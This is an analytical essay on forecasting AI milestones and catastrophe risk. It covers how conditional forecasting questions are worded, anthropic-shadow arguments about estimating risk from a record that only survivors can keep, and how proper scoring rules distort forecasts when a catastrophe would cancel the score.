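Defining a catastrophe by its cause is harder. Some LEAP panelists argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. If two states fight over chip factories, or someone uses a chatbot to design a virus, a judge could classify the resulting catastrophe as caused by AI or not. It is easier to establish when a catastrophe happened than what caused it. A condition that excludes any catastrophe before the milestone therefore removes most of the need to determine the cause, and it keeps the futures in which the new system causes a catastrophe after the milestone.

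Regulation may be the most important gap, because it is much more likely than a global catastrophe. The median LEAP expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If such restrictions count as a "major negative disruption", the condition excludes about half of all futures and leaves only those with light regulation.

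How much regulation matters also depends on how the milestone is defined. AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so a ban on using a finished system would not delay its milestone. LEAP requires AGI to be commercially available, so a government that kept a finished AGI off the market would delay LEAP's milestone.

### When the condition fails

On a forecasting platform, the writer also has to say what happens to the forecasts if the condition turns out false. The usual choice is to annul them.

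Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022) asks when the last human will die. If the condition holds, no human will be left to receive a score. If it fails, forecasters wait until 2300 and the administrators presumably annul the question without scoring anyone.

The answers can still be informative, but they are easy to misread. In early 2025 the median date was March 2046, but this is the median only among futures in which AI causes human extinction, so it isn't a prediction that humanity will die out in the 2040s. A forecaster who accepts that median and gives AI extinction a 4% chance before 2300 should give it a 2% chance by March 2046.

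The "Five Years After AGI" questions have a timing problem. In will_aldred's question about extinction, the five years start when AGI arrives, but the question is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2036. The five years will be over by then only if AGI arrives by the start of 2031. If it arrives in 2034, the administrators will have to postpone the resolution or resolve the question after two years instead of five. A question in this form needs a resolution date set relative to the milestone, and a rule for what happens if the milestone is never reached.

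Another question in the series, on how happy people will be five years after AGI, covers only futures with survivors. Anyone using it to decide whether building AGI is a good idea would also have to account for the futures in which no one survives.

### When the judge is dead

Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe* is about the level of AI risk people should have assessed in 2023. Its author promises to poll philosophers, AI professors, superintelligences and other experts in 2100. When a commenter asked what happens if the author is dead by then, the author replied that whoever is in charge should reproduce the planned poll as closely as possible. This rule is sensible but would be safer in the question's criteria than in a comment.

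The price of that market is an estimate of what survivors will think the risk was, not of the risk itself. Another commenter expected enormous hindsight bias, since everyone who answers the poll will know that humanity survived.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022 with 169 forecasters. Its question about AGI depended on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, co-author of the two early surveys, would affirm that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023).

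Bostrom turns 77 in 2050 and would turn 127 in 2100. Read literally, the forecasts place more than half of the probability between those years. This makes sense only if someone else may answer for him or if AI keeps him alive. Otherwise his death would limit the probability, however fast AI progressed. Like the LEAP panel, he would also have to live long enough after AGI arrives to comment on it.

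The tournament's organizers later asked the forecasters directly about AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor or has an equally profound effect. The median superforecaster gave it a 13% chance by 2070, lower than the 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050. Perhaps forecasters expected him to accept a weaker system than the survey's definition required. But only about 30 superforecasters answered the Bostrom question, while 78 answered the survey question, and the survey offered no reward for accuracy, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of using Bostrom as judge.

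Naming a judge settles whether a system is AGI, which experts may otherwise argue about for years. But every forecast then reflects the forecaster's view of the judge as well as their view of AI.

### When the title and the fine print differ

Manifold's question *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* uses a definition of humans from Metaculus that covers only biological people. If everyone were living happily in computers by 2030, the question would resolve Yes, and one of the site's users pointed out that those who bet on Yes could then collect their winnings. The question about surviving to 2100 also counts any non-biological successors that people voluntarily became. If the move into computers were voluntary, the same future would therefore count as extinction under the first question and survival under the second, and readers couldn't tell this from the titles.

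LEAP ran into this problem in June 2026, shortly after asking when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. The US government issued a directive suspending foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive did not count, although many people would call it a restriction, because the criteria required the government to restrict the initial release and both models were already out.

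Writing up the results can also introduce a mismatch. An earlier LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what share of panelists would eventually choose each description as the best match. The report presented the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 30% chance and expects the panel to be unanimous either way. The forecaster then expects the share choosing "rapid" to be either 0% or 100%, with 0% more likely, and could reasonably answer either 30% or 0%.

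titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, argued that many respondents had probably misread the question, which was long and had no reminder of what they were estimating. The LEAP team corrected the report's wording but maintained that its main findings stood. As *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* points out, respondents also had only those three scenarios to choose from. A war that closed the laboratories in 2028 would have to go under slow progress, along with every future in which AI research simply proved difficult.

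### A drafting procedure

1. Decide what the number is for, and choose one of the four probabilities. Someone planning for the real world usually needs the unconditional one. Someone studying how hard AI is to build wants the catastrophe-removed one.
2. Define the milestone so that a judge can check it soon after it happens. Say whether a finished system counts if its developer has not released it or a government forbids its sale.
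3. Define the catastrophe by effects that people can observe, with numbers. If the concern is interrupted research, include a threshold for research as well as one for deaths.
4. Give the condition a start and an end. Say whether it excludes catastrophes before the milestone, before the deadline or before resolution.
5. List the setbacks that do not count as catastrophes. Laws, treaties, voluntary pauses, recessions and regional wars all need a decision.
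6. State what happens if the condition fails, and what happens if the facts are unclear. If the catastrophe only delays the judge, say how long forecasters should wait.
7. Name a judge and a successor, and put both in the criteria. Avoid relying on one person's opinion or on a panel that may close.
8. Put the condition in the title, and repeat it beside the box where people type their answer.
9. Write a separate question about the catastrophe, with the same definitions and dates.
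10. Test the draft by working out the answer for a safe arrival, no arrival, an interruption and a fatal arrival. Then have a few people answer it while thinking aloud, as AI Impacts does with its surveys, and rewrite whatever they misunderstand.

The ninth step is similar to titotal's advice that LEAP ask directly for the probability of each level of progress and put anything needed for scoring in additional questions. The early surveys partly did this. Müller and Bostrom asked separately how good or bad the AI's long-run effects would be, and the average respondent put 18% on "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". But "in the long run" has no deadline, so nobody can combine the 18% with a dated forecast of the milestone.

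### One question rewritten

Forecasting questions are often as badly worded as "Assuming no major disruption, will we have AGI by 2040?" This question leaves out what AGI is, who "we" are and who decides the answer. A reader also can't tell whether a pandemic, a treaty or the AGI's own behaviour would count as a disruption, or whether "by 2040" includes that year.

The replacement is a pair of questions that share these definitions:

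> AGI is an AI system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all the desk work in every occupation. It counts from the day its developer finishes it, whether or not it is for sale. A halting catastrophe is an event from any cause, including AI, that within a year of its start either kills more than 10% of the people then alive or stops all training of new AI models for six months. Laws, treaties and companies' own decisions to pause are not catastrophes. The platform's administrators decide both questions by 30 June 2042. If the platform has closed, the university institute named in the rules decides from the same text.

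The milestone question is then:

> If no halting catastrophe starts between today and 31 December 2040, will a developer finish an AGI in that time? If one does start, the administrators will annul this question.

And the catastrophe question is:

> Which of these will be true of the period from today to 31 December 2040?
>
> (a) No halting catastrophe starts.
>
> (b) One starts, and no developer finishes an AGI.
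>
> (c) A developer finishes an AGI, and the first halting catastrophe starts afterwards.
>
> (d) A halting catastrophe starts, and a developer finishes an AGI afterwards.

The milestone question gives the survival-conditioned probability, where "survival" means that no halting catastrophe has started. The catastrophe question has four answers because a Yes or No would not show whether AGI came first. Option (d) is there because a catastrophe of this size might interrupt research for a few years without ending it.

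Together they let a reader calculate the unconditional probability of AGI by multiplying the milestone answer by the probability of (a), then adding the probabilities of (c) and (d). In the 20-year example, the milestone answer is 57.9% and options (a) to (d) have probabilities of 71.5%, 11.6%, 16.8% and zero, which gives 58.2%, as before. Calculating the catastrophe-removed probability still requires an assumption about the histories under (b).

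The pair is several times longer than the original, and people who skim it will make mistakes. If a pandemic killed 11% of humanity but left the laboratories running, the pair would also annul a milestone question that the administrators could have resolved. Raising the death threshold would prevent this, but the forecast would then include more damaged worlds, and readers may take it to describe normal conditions.

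## Estimating catastrophe risk from a history that only survivors can record

To estimate the probability of catastrophe, a forecaster needs a rate, which usually comes from counting past events. Historians can count wars and pandemics, and geologists can count eruptions and craters. But survivors will always count zero catastrophes that killed everyone, however high the risk was.

### The anthropic shadow

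Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, used a simple model to put a size on this problem. Let P be the chance that a disaster, such as a giant volcanic eruption, happens in a given period, and let Q be the chance that it kills everyone if it happens. (Ćirković's own formulas use Q for the chance of survival.)

Suppose the chance of an eruption, P, is 10%, and the chance that an eruption kills everyone on the planet, Q, is 90%. Out of 1,000 inhabited planets, 100 have an eruption, and 90 of those lose everyone. Survivors remain on 910 planets, of which 900 had no eruption and 10 had one. If the survivors pooled their records, they would find an eruption in the past of only 1.1% of their planets, though the true chance is 9.1 times as high.

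Suppose an event has probability P and, if it happens, leaves no survivors with probability Q. Survivors then find the event in a share P(1 − Q)/(1 − PQ) of their histories, and its true probability is (1 − PQ)/(1 − Q) times that share.

| Chance of the event (P) | Chance it kills everyone (Q) | Share of survivors who find it in their past | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1.1% | 9.1 |
| 50% | 90% | 9.1% | 5.5 |
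| 50% | 10% | 47.4% | 1.06 |
| 50% | 100% | 0% | Infinite |

The factor of 5.5 comes from Ćirković's hypothetical example of an eruption like that of Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago. By one speculative account, the Toba eruption left only about 1,000 people alive. The bias almost disappears for disasters that rarely kill everyone, and it grows without limit as Q approaches 100%.

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) concluded that we should have "no confidence" in probability estimates based on history for events that would certainly wipe out humanity. They criticized physicists who had argued that particle colliders are safe because the Earth has survived billions of years of more energetic natural collisions. They argued that no matter how often such collisions destroyed planets, we would still find ourselves on a planet that had survived.

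Ćirković and his co-authors limit this problem to hazards whose rates we estimate mainly from traces on Earth. We can estimate some other rates with methods that don't depend on our having survived. For example, astronomers can count asteroids with telescopes, and can work out from the stars around us how often a star is likely to pass close by.

Some later work treats the anthropic shadow as real but modest. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, estimates that in most plausible cases, accounting for it reduces how long we should expect the Earth to stay habitable by a factor of 10 to 100, which would still leave millions of years. Turchin worries more that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue, so that a small human action could trigger it.

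### Why survivors may still trust their records

The model calculates what survivors will see from a known P. A forecaster has to infer P from the record, and Thomas argues that the factor cannot simply be applied to that inference.

Suppose the people of one planet have records covering 91 periods, with a single eruption that they survived. They know that such eruptions kill everyone 90% of the time. The observed rate is 1 in 91, or 1.1%, which is what survivors would typically see if the true rate were 10%. This match does not by itself show that the true rate is 10%.

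But a planet with a true rate of 10% has only about a 0.02% chance of surviving all 91 periods, compared with 40% for a planet with a true rate of 1.1%. Survival therefore favours the lower rate by about 2,160 to 1. Given survival, a record with exactly one eruption favours the higher rate by about 4 to 1, which is the only one of these two ratios included in the shadow argument. Together, the two ratios favour the lower rate by about 530 to 1.

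This is true for any record. The chance of seeing k eruptions in n periods, none of them fatal, is proportional to P^k × (1 − P)^(n−k) × (1 − Q)^k. The last factor doesn't contain P, so the deadliness of eruptions doesn't affect which P fits best, and the best fit is the observed rate k/n. To get the shadow's correction, a forecaster has to divide by (1 − PQ)^n, the chance of surviving all n periods, and the whole dispute is about whether to do so. Dividing treats survival as given from the start, so the forecaster learns nothing from it.

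The obvious reason to divide is that survivors could not have observed anything but survival. Thomas answers with a story about Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where there are no eruptions. Jill studies the Earth's history and could have discovered that everyone there had died, so she can surely count the Earth's survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything Jill knows about the Earth. The only other thing he knows is that he is Jack, and it is hard to see why that should be evidence about volcanoes.

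Defenders of the anthropic shadow often compare it to fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. Catching only big fish is no evidence about small ones, since the net could not have held them. In Thomas's version, someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, so the large holes are evidence that there are no small fish, even though the net still could not have caught any. Estimates of catastrophe risk should likewise depend on what all the evidence supports, including the evidence that observers exist.

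For events that always kill everyone, the observed rate is zero, and an estimate of exactly zero would be too low. This error can arise without any survivorship effect. For example, if a coin has landed tails 1,000 times in a row, an estimate of zero for the chance of heads would also be too low.

Thomas makes the same reply to Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who estimated natural extinction risk in 2019 from the roughly 200,000 years that our species has existed. Surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the extinction rate is 1 in 100 million a year than if it is 7 in 100,000 a year. If a species takes 200,000 years to start studying its past, their correction for selection removes this evidence entirely. Thomas objects that they take for granted that humans survived long enough to become observers, even though that survival is itself strong evidence of a low rate.

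The anthropic shadow does limit what we can learn about other planets. Ćirković's original paper was mainly about whether the Earth's history of catastrophes is typical of the galaxy, and a planet with people on it is a poor sample for that. In a forum discussion of Thomas's paper, trammell commented that the Earth's long record is growing evidence that this planet is hospitable, but that it would be a mistake to infer the same of others.

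### Self-sampling and self-indication

The Jack and Jill example settles the question only for people who accept ordinary reasoning about chances. Philosophers have proposed special rules for reasoning about one's own existence, and a defender of the anthropic shadow might hope that one of these rules supports it.

The self-sampling assumption is that you should reason as if you were a random draw from all the observers who actually exist in your reference class, meaning the group you take yourself to belong to. The self-indication assumption is that your existence is evidence for theories on which there are more observers.

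An example in *How to Select Observers* (Garisto, 2020) shows why they can disagree. Suppose you choose at random between an urn with 2 numbered balls and an urn with 6, then draw ball number 2. The odds are 3 to 1 that you chose the small urn, because each of its balls was three times as likely to be drawn. But suppose instead that you are a prisoner in a full prison with one block of 2 cells and another of 6, and you find you are in cell number 2. The odds are even that you are in the small block, because each block has one cell with that number.

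The Doomsday Argument applies self-sampling to the future of humanity, using the same reasoning as in the urn example. Being born early in history is more likely if history is short, so people who use the argument expect a short one. Self-indication gives long histories extra weight from the start because they contain more people, which cancels the shift toward short ones, as in the prison example.

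Taylor, in *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, calculated that neither assumption supports the shadow, though she had expected self-sampling to do so. Her example compares two theories that start out equally likely, one giving the Cold War a 99% chance of killing everyone and the other a 10% chance. A billion people live before it, and another billion live afterwards if humanity survives. Someone living after the Cold War should favour the safer theory by 90 to 1 under either assumption, exactly as in ordinary updating. The assumptions agree because every world that still fits the evidence contains the same number of people.

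The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions can disagree when more years may still follow. In the same forum discussion, trammell considers a yearly extinction risk that is equally likely to be 50% or 10%. If the world lasts two years at most, someone alive in the second year should give the higher risk a 36% chance under both assumptions. If a third year is possible, self-sampling gives 40% and self-indication still gives 36%. The difference comes from the Doomsday Argument, which is about how many people are still to come. Under both assumptions, surviving the first year is evidence for the lower risk.

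Lukas Finnveden found a case slightly more favorable to the shadow. If two planets face the same unknown risk, self-sampling gives the higher risk a probability of about 38%, even without a third year. With a vast number of planets, the probability rises to 41%. A full shadow requires it to return to the original 50%, which happens only if there are many planets and the reference class contains only people who live after the danger has passed. Finnveden calls such a class "wild" and found no argument for it in the paper by Ćirković and his co-authors, which never mentions reference classes.

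The Doomsday Argument is still disputed. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, avoids its conclusion by using a version of the principle that people should match their beliefs to the chances they know. Garisto finds that the argument needs assumptions that seem somewhat unreasonable. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, claims that a version of it works under both the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions, and estimates a catastrophe risk of about 0.2% a year, or 18% over a century. Simpson derives this estimate from the number of people born so far, so an AI forecaster could use it only as a starting point.

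### Tegmark and Bostrom's bound

Forecasters who still distrust survival as evidence can look for evidence that does not depend on our survival. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, did this for cosmic disasters. They note that the planets from Mercury to Neptune have not turned into black holes or exotic matter in 4.6 billion years. This is useful evidence because we would probably be here to notice if one had.

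This does not help with vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. It would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming or see that it had happened elsewhere. For this case, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date when the Earth formed.

Suppose such disasters sterilize any region of space once every τ years on average, so that a region survives for time t with probability e^(−t/τ). If τ is small, few regions last long enough for late-forming planets to produce observers, so nearly all observers live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is more surprising if the disasters are more frequent.

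The calculation doesn't require knowing how long intelligent life takes to evolve. If a planet forms at time a and takes a further time b to produce observers, the chance that its region survives long enough is e^(−(a+b)/τ), which equals e^(−a/τ) times e^(−b/τ). The factor e^(−b/τ) is the same for early and late planets, so it cancels when we compare them. Using an existing estimate of when habitable planets formed, Tegmark and Bostrom ruled out a τ below 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence and below 1.1 billion years with 99.9%.

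For comparison, taking the Earth's 4.6 billion years of survival at face value would rule out a τ below 1.5 billion years with 95% confidence. The two methods agree to within a factor of two, so the shadow makes little practical difference in this case. Tegmark and Bostrom's method avoids taking survival at face value, but it relies on another debatable assumption, that we are typical observers.

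Their bound covers particle accelerators, because similar collisions happen far more often in nature. They put the yearly risk from accelerators below one in a trillion. The bound does not cover disasters that become possible only with a new technology, so planet formation dates can't be used to estimate how dangerous AI is.

### Five quiet years of AI

Suppose one forecaster puts the annual risk of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone at 10%, and another puts it at 1%. We initially find them equally credible. Five years then pass without such a catastrophe.

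The chance of five quiet years is 0.9⁵, or 59%, if the first forecaster is right, and 0.99⁵, or 95%, if the second is. After five quiet years, ordinary updating therefore favours the second forecaster by 1.61 to 1 and raises the probability that the second is right from 50% to 62%.

The first forecaster might object that anyone comparing the two forecasts after five years was bound to find five quiet years, even if the hazard was 10% and we were lucky. On this view, the odds should stay at 1 to 1.

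The reply is that the comparison might never have happened. Before the five years began, both forecasters could have agreed that the chance of nobody being left to make it was 41% under the first theory and 5% under the second. We now know that somebody was left. A Martian watching the Earth would update by 1.61 to 1 in favor of the second theory, and people on Earth have the same evidence.

The special assumptions give the following odds if equal numbers of people live before and after the five years:

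| Treatment of survival | Odds in favour of the 1% forecaster |
|---|---|
| Ordinary updating | 1.61 to 1 |
| Self-indication | 1.61 to 1 |
| Self-sampling, one civilization | 1.61 to 1 |
| Self-sampling, a vast number of civilizations with the same hazard | 1.31 to 1 |
| The same, but counting only people who live after the five years | 1 to 1 |

The case for counting survival as evidence seems much stronger. To reject it completely, a forecaster has to assume that the universe is full of civilizations and also adopt a reference class that hardly anyone defends.

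Even then, the quiet years would be evidence about catastrophes that people could survive. If half of AI catastrophes would leave survivors, someone who refuses to learn from survival should still favour the 1% forecaster by 1.28 to 1, because a 10% hazard would have been more likely to produce a visible disaster. If nine in ten would leave survivors, the odds rise to 1.54 to 1.

The dispute also makes a fairly small difference here. Averaged over the two forecasters, the hazard for the sixth year is 5.5% if survival is not counted as evidence and 4.4% if it is counted in full. After 20 quiet years, the two figures would be much further apart, at 5.5% and 2.2%.

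A more serious problem for AI is that the hazard is unlikely to be constant. If the first forecaster meant a 10% risk per year only once human-level AI exists, years without a catastrophe before then leave the odds at 1 to 1, whether or not there is an anthropic shadow.

### Karlin's reversed argument

Karlin (2025), in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, applies the anthropic shadow to the future. If AGI is close, dangerous and hard to make safe, worlds that survive will contain vastly more experience than worlds that don't, including memories and simulations of our own time. If the present moment is a random draw from all these experiences, it probably belongs to a world that survives. Karlin concludes that, under these assumptions, something will probably stop AI in the next few years.

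Karlin calls this a "Rollback" and thinks its most likely forms are a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, or an AI-linked biological attack that makes AI taboo. He also suggests that the shadow might explain why so much of the world's chip production ended up in Taiwan, a disputed island.

Historians in surviving worlds will find more lucky interruptions than anyone should have forecast. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a war stops AI, and otherwise a 50% chance that a dangerous AI arrives and kills everyone. Civilization then survives in 65 of 100 histories, and a war stopped AI in 30 of those 65, or 46%. But a forecaster today doesn't know that civilization will survive, and should put the chance of such a war at 30%.

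Karlin tries to close this gap by making our survival likely in advance, but the usual assumptions don't make it likely. Suppose a surviving world eventually contains 1,000 times as many people as a doomed one. Self-indication makes surviving worlds 1,000 times more likely, but the chance of finding ourselves this early in such a world is 1,000 times smaller, so the chance of war stays at 30%. Under self-sampling only the second effect applies, so survival of any kind becomes very unlikely and the chance of war falls below 0.1%.

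The argument therefore depends on the memories and simulations, which would put many moments like ours in the surviving worlds. That requires simulated people to be conscious and future people to want to simulate us. Karlin admits that the theory "could just be false", and that AI might be safe by default or decades away.

Two commenters on the post raised further objections. Ape in the coat compared the argument to believing that God-given psychic powers protect civilization, but with another name for the magic. avturchin accepted the framework but pointed out that Karlin's war would delay AGI by only about five years. To outweigh everyone who lived before the war, civilization would have to stay near its present level for something like 1,000 years.

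A war over Taiwan may still be likely for ordinary political reasons. Forecasters should estimate its probability from those reasons and should not raise that estimate on the grounds that civilization needs rescuing.

### Subtracting one to undo survival

If survival is evidence, people who estimate the risk afterwards will have evidence that forecasters lack. Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign to our survival* tries to exclude that evidence. In 2100, a panel of experts will estimate the probability that humanity would survive from 2024 to 2100 and express it as a beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a probability using two numbers, alpha and beta.

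Alpha is roughly a count of successes and beta a count of failures, and the average estimate is alpha divided by their sum. Each new success adds one to alpha. The panel will have seen humanity survive once, so the question about alpha resolves to the experts' median alpha minus one, and the question about beta resolves to their median beta unchanged.

The correction is exact in a simple case. Suppose the right estimate today is 80%, from an alpha of 4 and a beta of 1. If the experts learn only that humanity survived, they will raise alpha to 5, and the estimate will rise to 83%. Subtracting one from alpha restores the 80%.

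But the experts will know far more than that humanity survived. They may know how AI systems worked and how close humanity came to disaster. Suppose again that AI is either safe or has a 40% chance of killing everyone, and that the two are equally likely, so the chance of survival is 80%. The safe theory is true in 62.5% of surviving worlds. If the experts can tell which theory was true, they will put the chance of survival at 100% in those worlds and at 60% in the rest, an average of 85%. Experts this certain would choose a very large alpha, and subtracting one from it would make little difference. Traders who believe the chance of survival is 80% would then do best by predicting close to 85%.

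The subtraction can also overcorrect. Experts trying to imagine what they should have believed in 2024 might already leave out their own survival. Subtracting it again would lower an alpha of 4 to 3, and the estimate from 80% to 75%. Telling the panel whether to count survival could avoid this. But the experts could not easily forget everything else they had learned, so the method works only for a panel that knows almost nothing. A separate problem is that traders may have no reason to care about a payout that extinction would cancel.

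### What a forecaster should do

Forecasters should count survival as evidence once, at its ordinary strength. To do this, they can estimate how probable the quiet years were under each theory and update the odds by the ratio of those probabilities. They should not multiply an observed rate by 9.1 or any other factor from the shadow model. They should also check whether a published estimate already takes the quiet years into account, because updating it again would count them twice.

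Even if survival counts as evidence of safety, a short record is weak evidence. Five years without a catastrophe cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a constant risk as high as 45% a year. The 81 years since 1945 without a nuclear war that killed everyone cannot rule out 3.6% a year. For new technologies, the shortage of data is usually a much bigger problem than the anthropic shadow, the bias that arises because only survivors can record history.

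Forecasters can learn more from evidence that would exist whether or not they were lucky. For AI, that means accidents people survived, near misses, and tests of how systems behave when they have a chance to cause harm. Taylor reports Michael Vassar's related point that nuclear wars would rarely kill everyone, so if they were common, we should expect to find traces of earlier ones.

Someone who is unsure about the anthropic shadow can give it some weight. In the example of the two forecasters, a person who sees a 10% chance that survival is no evidence of lower risk would put the hazard for the sixth year at 4.6% instead of 4.4%. Deciding whether the next generation of AI systems is more dangerous than the last will probably change the estimate much more.

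## Scoring forecasts when a catastrophe would cancel the score

In the 100-histories example, a forecaster who believed the probability was 64% would have expected the best score from reporting 60%, because a platform can score forecasts only in histories without a catastrophe. A few lines of algebra give the best report for any belief and any level of risk.

### Deriving the best report

Suppose a forecaster gives the milestone a probability of q. Civilization survives long enough to score the question with probability a if the milestone arrives, and with probability b if it doesn't. S(p, 1) is the penalty for reporting p when the answer is Yes, and S(p, 0) is the penalty when it is No. If a catastrophe cancels the question, there is no penalty, whatever the forecaster reported. The expected penalty is

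qa × S(p, 1) + (1 − q)b × S(p, 0)

The two weights, qa and (1 − q)b, add up to the overall chance of survival, R. Taking R outside gives

R × [r × S(p, 1) + (1 − r) × S(p, 0)], where r = qa/R

The bracketed term is the penalty that someone who believed r would expect if the platform scored every case. Under a proper scoring rule, that person minimizes this penalty by reporting r. The report can't change R, so r is also the best report here. Since qa is the chance that the milestone arrives and civilization survives, r is the survival-conditioned probability.

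The result is easier to use in odds form. The odds in the best report are the forecaster's honest odds multiplied by a/b, so only the ratio of the two survival chances matters. The same calculation applies to traders when a catastrophe would void their winnings.

The derivation assumes that forecasters care only about getting a good score. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025), a review of more than 25 ways to reward answers that nobody can check, similarly assumes that respondents don't care what anyone does with their answers. People who forecast extinction often care a great deal about how their forecasts are used, so many of them may ignore the incentive.

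### From an honest report to a report of zero

If a catastrophe is equally likely whether or not the milestone arrives, a equals b and forecasters still get the best expected score by reporting honestly. Suppose a solar storm has a 20% chance of destroying the platform's records, whatever happens in AI. Every expected score shrinks by a fifth, which may make forecasters less willing to do research, but the best report stays the same. In a more practical example from Lehmann, people who forecast whether ten studies would replicate still have a reason to be honest even if the organizers will repeat only one of the ten.

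A war that stops AI research is different, because it makes the answer No as well as cancelling the score. In the version of the 100 histories with 16 interruptions and 4 fatal arrivals, a forecaster who believes 52% does best by reporting 60%. Cancelled scores can therefore raise forecasts as well as lower them.

The distortion is greatest when the forecast event is itself the catastrophe. Lehmann puts such questions in a separate class, where observing the truth would make the reward meaningless. For example, a manager asks an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter, and promises to pay for accuracy after the quarter ends. If the firm goes bankrupt, the employee gets nothing. Under the Brier score, the only penalty the employee can receive is p², where p is the reported probability of bankruptcy, so the best report is zero whether the employee thinks the risk is 5% or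 95%.

A small chance of payment changes this only slightly. If the employee puts the risk of bankruptcy at 20%, and a bankrupt firm has a 5% chance of paying, the best report is 1.2%. The answer is the same if payment is certain but the money would be worth only 5% as much to the employee after a bankruptcy. Lehmann's other example is a catastrophic pandemic, after which experts might be alive but have little interest in collecting a reward.

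AI milestones usually fall between these extremes. Suppose a forecaster gives the milestone a 40% chance, and thinks the risk of a catastrophe before scoring is 30% if the milestone arrives and 1% if it doesn't. The chance that the platform survives is 87.4%, made up of 28% (0.4 × 0.7) in which the milestone arrives and 59.4% (0.6 × 0.99) in which it doesn't. The best report is therefore 28/87.4, or 32%.

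Other risks give different reports for the same 40% belief:

| Risk if the milestone arrives | Risk if it does not | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 42% |
| 30% | 30% | 40% |
| 5% | 1% | 39% |
| 30% | 1% | 32% |
| 90% | 1% | 6% |
| 100% | 1% | 0% |

Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe therefore has almost no reason to misreport their forecast. The people most worried about AI have the most to gain from misreporting, so this incentive distorts their forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive the most.

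The reward for shading is also small. On Metaculus' scale, the forecaster in the main example can expect 6.6 points from reporting 40% and 8.3 from reporting 32%. Luck matters far more on any single question. Reporting 32% earns 18 points more than reporting 40% if the answer is No, and 32 points less if it is Yes. Forecasters are therefore unlikely to learn this strategy from their results, and those who use it probably found it by reasoning about the scoring rule.

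### Forecasting a date

Suppose a forecasting platform asks when a milestone will arrive, and the question runs for 50 years. The milestone has a constant hazard of 5% a year, so the honest median is 13.9 years. If it arrives, there is a 50% chance that it causes a catastrophe before the platform can score anyone. There are no other risks.

The milestone arrives within 50 years in 91.8% of histories, and the platform survives in half of those, or 45.9% of all histories. Forecasters are also scored in the 8.2% of histories where the milestone doesn't arrive, which brings the total to 54.1%. The best-scoring median is 15.6 years, the time by which the milestone has arrived in half of the scored histories.

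The shift is small because the catastrophe removes early and late arrivals in the same proportion. The median moves only because histories without an arrival count for more. With a 100-year question, there are hardly any such histories, and the best-scoring median is 14.0 years. With a 30-year question, it is 18.9 years. With a 20-year question, the forecaster does best by giving more than half of the probability to "not within 20 years", despite believing that the median is 13.9 years.

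Only catastrophes before resolution affect scoring, so the platform can reduce the problem by resolving questions quickly. Suppose the AI instead creates a continuing danger of 2% a year from the day it arrives. If the platform waits until year 50 to score everyone, the best-scoring median is 20.3 years, because an early arrival leaves more time for a catastrophe. If the platform resolves the question and publishes scores within a month of the AI's arrival, the median returns to 13.9 years, although the AI is just as dangerous.

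The 50-year limit does no harm by itself. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) study forecasts that stop at a fixed date, such as a seven-day river forecast that may end before any flood. They prove that an organizer can still score medians and other quantiles properly, for example by treating every forecast or outcome beyond the limit as though it fell on the limit.

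Forecasts of the average date can't be scored this way, because the average depends on what happens after the limit. In the example, the average wait for the milestone is 20 years. If the 8.2% of arrivals after year 50 all came in year 1000 instead, the average would be 96 years, even though the first 50 years would be unchanged. A question writer should therefore ask for a median date. But Taggart and colleagues' results apply only when the limit is the same for every outcome, which isn't the case if the milestone causes the catastrophe.

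### The forecaster's dilemma

The opposite problem arises when people check forecasts only after a disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that if only disasters count, always predicting disaster becomes a worthwhile strategy. Nobody prosecutes seismologists for giving too many warnings in quiet years, but after the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter. The scientists won their appeal.

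Lerch and colleagues showed the effect in a simulation with 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a signal and larger random noise. A perfect forecaster reported the signal, while an "extremist" always added 2.5 to it. Over all outcomes, the perfect forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Over only the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.35. The same reversal happened when they scored full probability distributions. The reversal disappears when the signal is strong, but forecasts of AI catastrophe are presumably closer to the noisy case.

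The two problems have the same mathematics. If an organizer multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, a forecaster does best by multiplying their honest probability for each outcome by its weight, rescaling the results to add up to 1, and reporting those. In the simulation, the largest outcomes had a weight of one and the rest zero. In the extinction problem, extinction has a weight of zero and every other outcome has a weight of one.

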